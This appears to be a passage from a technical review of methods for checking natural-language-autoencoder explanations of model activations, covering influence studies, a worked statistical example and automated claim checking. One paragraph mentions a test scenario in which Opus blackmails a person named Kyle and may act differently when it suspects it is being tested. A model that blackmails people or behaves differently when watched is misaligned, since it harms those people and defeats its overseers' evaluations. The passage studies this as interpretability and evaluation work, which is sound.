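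*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* proposes making this a routine check. A checker edits one claim about what an activation does and compares the reconstructions from before and after the edit. If they hardly differ, the claim remains unverified. Otherwise, the checker steers the model with the difference and sees whether it behaves as the edited claim implies. Most of the work is automatic once a natural language autoencoder exists, so an auditor could test a sample of claims instead of only the most interesting one.

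Interventions often fail for technical reasons, so a failure should usually change a checker's mind less than a success. Suppose that an intervention based on a true explanation changes the behaviour as predicted half the time, while one based on a false explanation does so 5% of the time. If an explanation initially has a 50% chance of being true, a success raises that chance to about 91%, but a failure lowers it only to about 34%. Failures are more informative if the same procedure has worked reliably on similar cases with known causes.

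### Influences that may not have changed the answer

An explanation can correctly identify a possible influence on a model without showing whether it affected the model's answer. For example, a model might represent a user's preference for option C but choose C for other reasons. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood tested whether such influences mattered, using released NLAs for two small models, one from the Qwen family and one from Gemma.

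Sood asked each model the same question with and without an influence, such as a statement that most people in a survey had chosen option C. A model counted as swayed if its answer changed to the suggested option. Sood then trained a simple classifier on only the words in the NLA's explanations of the influenced runs, and tested it on new questions.

From explanations of answers to survey questions, the classifier could identify the model's answer almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.98. It could also identify the direction of the influence fairly well, with an AUC of at least 0.81 where there was enough data to measure it. But its AUC for whether the influence had changed the answer was only about 0.6, not far above chance. For two of the influences on Qwen, the explanations were no more useful than knowing the answer alone:

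| Influence | Answer alone | NLA explanation | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's stated preference | 0.616 | 0.601 | 0.683 |
| A survey of most people | 0.579 | 0.577 | 0.859 |

The probe read the same activations as the NLA, so its score for the survey influence suggests that the activations contained information about whether the answer had changed, and that the NLA's explanations omitted it. The evidence is much weaker for the stated preference. On another dataset, the classifier scored between 0.83 and 0.92 using the explanations, but the dataset had only 32 distinct claims, so similar wording may have made the task easier.

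Sood also added a sentence to each explanation, saying either that the influence had changed the answer or that it had not. The true sentence improved the reconstruction no more than the false one. If this holds more generally, NLA training does little to reward the verbalizer for saying whether an influence changed the answer.

Bazzani and Mossing studied the same problem with misleading hints. They showed Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the correct option, followed by one with the square beside a wrong option. If Qwen chose the wrong option, they removed the hint and asked again to find out whether the hint had caused the mistake. A judge model then tried to tell from the NLA's explanation whether the hint was the cause. An earlier NLA test used similar prompts, but its only question was whether the squares marked correct answers, which anyone who knows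 the answers can tell from the text.

The judge's performance improved during the first 100 training steps, but neither longer training nor any of the researchers' improvements to the NLA raised it further. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Sood's probe suggests that they do contain some for at least one influence, and so does Denamganaï's, which detected the effect of a hint that the explanations never mentioned. The results may differ because the researchers chose different influences and activations.

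Indirect clues in the explanations don't help much either. Karvonen and colleagues searched NLA output for clues that supported a proposed cause of a behaviour. They found at least one in 47% of cases where changing the proposed cause affected the behaviour, but also in 30% of cases where it didn't. Adding these clues to a prediction based on the transcript raised the AUC by only 0.001.

When the possible influence is a hint or a user's opinion, it is better to remove it from the prompt and run the model again. Evaluation awareness is harder to remove, because no single phrase in the prompt contains it and a more realistic prompt may change the task in other ways. The closest equivalent is to steer the model away from the suspicion that it is being tested and see whether its decisions change, using other vectors of the same length as controls. If Opus then blackmailed Kyle much more often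 than it did under the control vectors, that would be evidence that the suspicion had made blackmail less likely.

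## Checking one explanation from claim to verdict

A checker should start with the easy tests, since a claim that fails one of them may not need the harder ones. Comparing an explanation with the input takes a minute, while steering a model requires access to its activations.

In an invented example, a user writes "hi, my python loop never stops and i dont get why" and pastes ten lines of code. In 27 of 30 replies, the target model defines a basic term such as "loop" or "variable" before it fixes the bug. An NLA reads an activation from the start of the reply and writes: "The user started Python last week. The model treats the user as a beginner."

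### Splitting the explanation into claims

"Treats the user as a beginner" could describe how the model replies, what its activations contain or why it replies that way. These need separate tests because, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out, a sentence can identify a state without saying what that state does. The explanation therefore contains four claims:

- **Input:** the user started Python last week.
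- **Behaviour:** the model defines basic terms for this user, and would do so less often for an experienced programmer.
- **Encoded content:** the activation contains the information that the user is a beginner.
- **Cause:** the model defines basic terms because of that information.

A language model can do the splitting, but someone should read its list. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), a program extracted 178 possible safety claims from model documentation, and three researchers judged that only 56 of them were safety claims.

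The input claim can be checked against the message alone. Lek and colleagues label such claims supported, contradicted or unsupported, and their judge model has to quote the source for either of the first two labels. The message doesn't mention when the user started Python, so this claim is unsupported and the checker drops it. This suggests that the NLA invents details, but it doesn't refute the other three claims.

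For the remaining claims, the checker writes down which results would count for and against them before running anything. The numbers here are invented.

| Step | What it tests | Keeps the claim | Sinks the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap in an activation from an expert's conversation | Encoded content | "Beginner" appears in 2 of 20 explanations | It appears in 15 of 20 |
| Repeat at ten tokens, five times each | Encoded content | 30 of 50 explanations mention inexperience | 1 of 50 does |
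| Predict replies to new versions of the message | Behaviour | A listener who has the claim predicts clearly better | The claim makes no difference |
| Paraphrase the explanation | Encoded content | "New to programming" rebuilds the activation as well as "beginner" does | Only the exact word works |
| Edit "beginner" to "expert" and steer | Cause | Definitions fall from 27 of 30 replies to 9, while a random vector leaves 26 | They stay at 27, although the procedure works in a similar case with a known cause |
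| Trace the computation without the explainer | Encoded content and cause | An attribution graph links features for inexperienced users to the definitions | It links the definitions only to the word "loop" |

### Cheap controls

The text-only control isn't in the table because it can't show that the claim is false. If an ordinary copy of the target model reads the message and also guesses "beginner", the claim may well be true, but the explanation adds little evidence for it.

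Using a copy of the target model as the reader tests whether an explanation adds to what the model can report when asked, but testing whether the auditor needed the explanation at all takes a stronger reader. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B for a blogger's age group, an essay writer's native language or the period in which a book was written, giving it either the text or an NLA's explanations of its own activations on that text. Qwen was more accurate with the explanations for nearly all of the 32 wordings they tried, so the explanations contained something that Qwen couldn't or wouldn't report from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when given only the text.

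Swapping the activation is more likely to refute the claim. Many people who ask about endless loops are beginners, so a verbalizer could write "beginner" whenever it detects one. The expert's conversation should therefore also be about an endless loop.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. Its title refers to a study in which neuroscientists showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper recommends testing each finding against an explicit alternative. Here the alternative is that the NLA writes "beginner" about anyone with a broken loop.

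A claim that recurs across explanations needs the same comparison. If inexperience appears in 30 of 50 explanations for this user and 28 of 50 for the expert, the repetition shows only that the verbalizer is consistent. With an Activation Oracle, the checker should also vary the question, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings raised or lowered their oracles' scores by about 10%.

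### Predicting new cases

For the prediction test, the checker writes 50 new versions of the message, for instance by correcting the spelling or adding "I've written C++ for ten years". The target model answers each version 30 times. Two listeners, only one of whom has the claim, predict whether most replies will define a basic term.

That listener should receive only the claim under test, because anything else in the explanation could also help it. Lek and colleagues had a judge model pick the true continuation of a text from ten candidates, using only an NLA's explanation. The judge was right 98% of the time with Anthropic's NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, even though most of the NLA's claims were false or unsupported.

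Suppose the listener with the claim gets 40 of the 50 cases right and the other gets 30. The difference $d$ is 20 percentage points. If the two results came from independent samples, the standard error would be

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{50}+\frac{0.6\times 0.4}{50}}\approx 0.089$$

The 95% interval is $d \pm 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$, or about 2 to 38 points. So the claim probably helps, but the gain could be anything from negligible to very large.

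The samples aren't independent, though, because both listeners predicted the same 50 cases. Some cases are easy for everyone and some are hard for everyone, and neither kind says anything about the claim. A paired analysis uses the cases where only one listener was right. The totals might break down like this:

| | Right without the claim | Wrong without the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with the claim** | 28 | 12 |
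| **Wrong with the claim** | 2 | 8 |

The difference is still (12 − 2)/50, or 20 points, but the standard error is now

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\frac{1}{50}\sqrt{12+2-\frac{(12-2)^2}{50}}\approx 0.069$$

This narrows the interval to about 6 to 34 points. Pairing doesn't always help the claim. If the listener with the claim had been the only one right in 20 cases and the only one wrong in 10, the totals would be the same, but the interval would run from about −1 to 41, because the claim would have changed many predictions, often for the worse. The checker should therefore record every prediction, not just the totals.

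Even a narrow interval covers only variations on this one message. To learn whether the model treats other users the same way, the checker has to start from other users' messages.

Picking the best of many explanations can make a useless one look helpful. Suppose an auditor generates 20 explanations, none of which helps, and tests each on 50 cases with a listener whose true accuracy is 60%. The scores will vary by chance, and the best of the 20 will average about 73%. An auditor who reports only that one will appear to have found a 13-point gain. Trying many tokens, layers or question wordings and keeping the best has the same effect. An auditor can avoid this by choosing on one set of cases and measuring the gain on another.

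### Paraphrase, intervention and an independent trace

If the claim has passed the earlier checks, the checker rewords it and looks at the reconstruction again. Passing this test rules out a code that depends on exact wording, but shows little else. Dingeto found that reconstructions from the Qwen2.5-7B NLA survived paraphrase but collapsed when he masked the content words, so the general subject of the text was apparently enough for the NLA to reconstruct from.

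The intervention should be a very small edit. Dingeto also found that an edit that changes more than its target claim can make the reconstruction appear several times more dependent on that claim. Changing "beginner" to "expert" is a fair test. If the edit also said that the expert wants a short answer, the test would be unfair because the request for brevity could remove the definitions on its own.

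The last step is to look for evidence that doesn't come from the explainer. To test what is encoded, the checker can train a linear probe on other conversations in which users state their experience, then apply it to this one. An attribution graph can provide evidence about the cause. If both point to the wording of the question instead of the user's experience, the beginner claim is doubtful, however often the NLA repeats it.

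### Checking from outputs alone

Many users see only a model's replies. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* calls a claim prompt-testable if someone can construct inputs whose visible responses provide evidence about it. The behaviour claim is prompt-testable, but the claim about the activation isn't, and neither would be a claim that a hidden system prompt tells the model to define its terms.

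These users can check the explanation against the input, ask for it several times, run the prediction test and edit the message. CHIVE, a system Karvonen and colleagues built to investigate unexpected behaviour, is a good example to follow for the edits. It fixes one yes-or-no question about the behaviour before the experiments start, and a separate model answers it for every response. For the claim in this example, the question could be "Does the reply define a basic programming term?" Fixing the question in advance prevents the checker from deciding that a friendly tone also counts as treating someone like a beginner.

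Each edit should change one thing. Adding "I've written C++ for ten years" also makes the message longer, so a second edit could add "I've lived in Leeds for ten years" to check the effect of the extra length. If the first edit lowers the rate from 27 of 30 replies to 8 and the second leaves it at 26, the behaviour claim holds for this message. If the first edit leaves it at 25, the claim fails. A behaviour that occurs in 30% of replies can't fall by 50 percentage points, CHIVE's threshold for an effect, so rarer behaviours need a lower threshold and more samples.

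The checker should also try to confirm rival explanations, such as the informal spelling, and then repeat the decisive edit with new wording. About 90% of the effects in CHIVE's evaluation data persisted in this kind of repeat test. A full investigation cost roughly $1 to $2 in fees for the investigating model, excluding the cost of running the target.

Editing a prompt can reveal causes that few people would guess. In one investigation, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt included the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the phrase was changed to "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy. This kind of evidence supports a claim like "the model gives fewer definitions when the message shows signs of experience", but it doesn't establish that the model represents the user as a beginner.

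### Combining the results

No single test settles the matter, so the checker needs a way to add the results up. Suppose a claim about encoded content has a 28% chance of being true before any testing, and that a test passes 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.20, or 4:

$$\frac{0.28}{0.72}\times 4 \approx 1.56 \qquad\qquad \frac{1.56}{1+1.56}\approx 0.61$$

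One pass therefore raises the chance to 61%. Passing a second, independent test with the same error rates raises the odds to 6.22 and the chance to 86%. If the claim fails the first test instead, the chance drops from 28% to 9%. The checker can estimate a test's error rates by running it on conversations where the users' experience is known.

The starting figure is harder to justify. It comes from the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about named entities in a text, and may not hold for claims about what a model believes. Bazzani and Mossing's accuracy score has the same limitation, since it covers only claims that a judge can check against the text. The choice of starting figure matters a great deal:

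| Starting chance | Source of the figure | After one pass | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | All claims, Qwen2.5-7B NLA | 23% | 55% |
| 28% | Named entities, Opus 4.6 NLA | 61% | 86% |
| 64% | Themes, Opus 4.6 NLA | 88% | 97% |

A checker should report the result for more than one starting figure. If the verdict changes between them, the claim needs another test.

The 86% also depends on the two tests being independent. If false claims pass both for the same reason, the second pass adds little evidence. For example, if 60% of the false claims that pass the first test also pass the second, instead of 20%, two passes raise the chance only to 67%.

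Tests that use the same reconstructor can easily share a flaw in this way. A private code like those in Dingeto's synthetic experiments could let a false claim pass both a reconstruction test and a steering test. It is better to pair a reconstruction test with a probe.

A misunderstanding that leads a model to make a claim could similarly lead it to accept that claim when it checks its own explanation. ELIA, a tool described in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), has the explaining model list the claims in its text. A program compares the numerical claims with the data, but the same model judges the more abstract ones. ELIA adds fixed rules to stop the model from approving claims it made up, but these may not catch such misunderstandings.

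Suppose the worked explanation passes the swapped-activation control, the prediction test and the probe, but steering has no effect and the checker has no similar case with a known cause. The checker would then conclude that the claim about last week is unsupported, and that the behaviour claim holds for this message and its variations. The activation probably encodes that the user is a beginner. The chance of this is about 86% if the starting figure is right and the swap and the probe count as independent tests. The checker still wouldn't know whether this information causes the definitions.

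### Automated claim checking

A language model can run part of this procedure. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) describes FAX, a system that drafts an explanation of another model's decision and then tries to refute it. FAX splits the draft into claims and plans up to three tests for each. It then edits the other model's input, reruns that model and marks each claim as refuted, corroborated or inconclusive. The final explanation omits or corrects refuted claims, and omits inconclusive ones or marks them as uncertain.

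The targets were three small networks, not language models, and they play Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Training rewarded one for finding diamonds and another for collecting items, and penalised the third for attacking monsters. A draft explanation might claim that a network made a stone pickaxe to get iron. FAX can test this by removing the iron from the game state and checking whether the network still makes the pickaxe.

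An evaluator model used each explanation to predict the network's actions in five edited game states, and a program checked the predictions to score the explanation. FAX scored 0.46 on average over 41 scenarios, compared with 0.20 for the best alternative. When the drafting model only reflected on its draft and rewrote it, the score was 0.18. In a paired comparison that started from identical drafts, FAX scored 0.22 higher than reflection, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.28. Reflection did no better than the unrevised draft, so it apparently doesn't make an explanation more faithful.

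It is less clear how much of the gain came from testing specific claims. FAX ran the target more often than the alternatives did, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare it with a system that had the same number of extra runs but didn't use them to test claims. The scoring and FAX's own tests both edit the game state, which gives an advantage to explanations that report the results of earlier edits. Kim and colleagues didn't run a study with human listeners. FAX also used about 38,700 tokens per question, compared with 14,900 for the same system without verification.

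On three standard datasets about diabetes, credit and reoffending, FAX scored 0.70, while an unaided language model that never ran the target scored 0.74. General knowledge was enough to predict these targets. When the researchers retrained each target without its most important feature, FAX scored 0.71 and the unaided model's score fell, although the paper reports that lower score as both 0.60 and 0.68.

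Kim and colleagues also warn that the evaluator derives its tests from each explanation's claims, so an explanation of a few simple behaviours may get easier tests than an explanation of a broad strategy. They recommend reading the score together with a rating of how informative the explanation is. For FAX, that rating was 0.90 both with and without verification.

Vague explanations can benefit in the same way, and training can encourage them. When Bazzani and Mossing penalised false claims throughout NLA training, the explanations contained fewer false claims, apparently because they became vaguer and more hedged. For a text about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary NLA's explanation wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola. The penalised NLA's explanation was an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation",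 which is hard to fault but not very informative. Applying the penalty only in a short final phase made the claims more accurate with little added vagueness.

Likewise, the claim "the model adapts to its user" would pass almost any test that "the model treats the user as a beginner" might fail. Kim and colleagues suggest adding a fixed set of test cases that doesn't depend on the explanation. Being hard to refute doesn't help a vague claim on such a set, because the claim gives the listener almost nothing to predict with.
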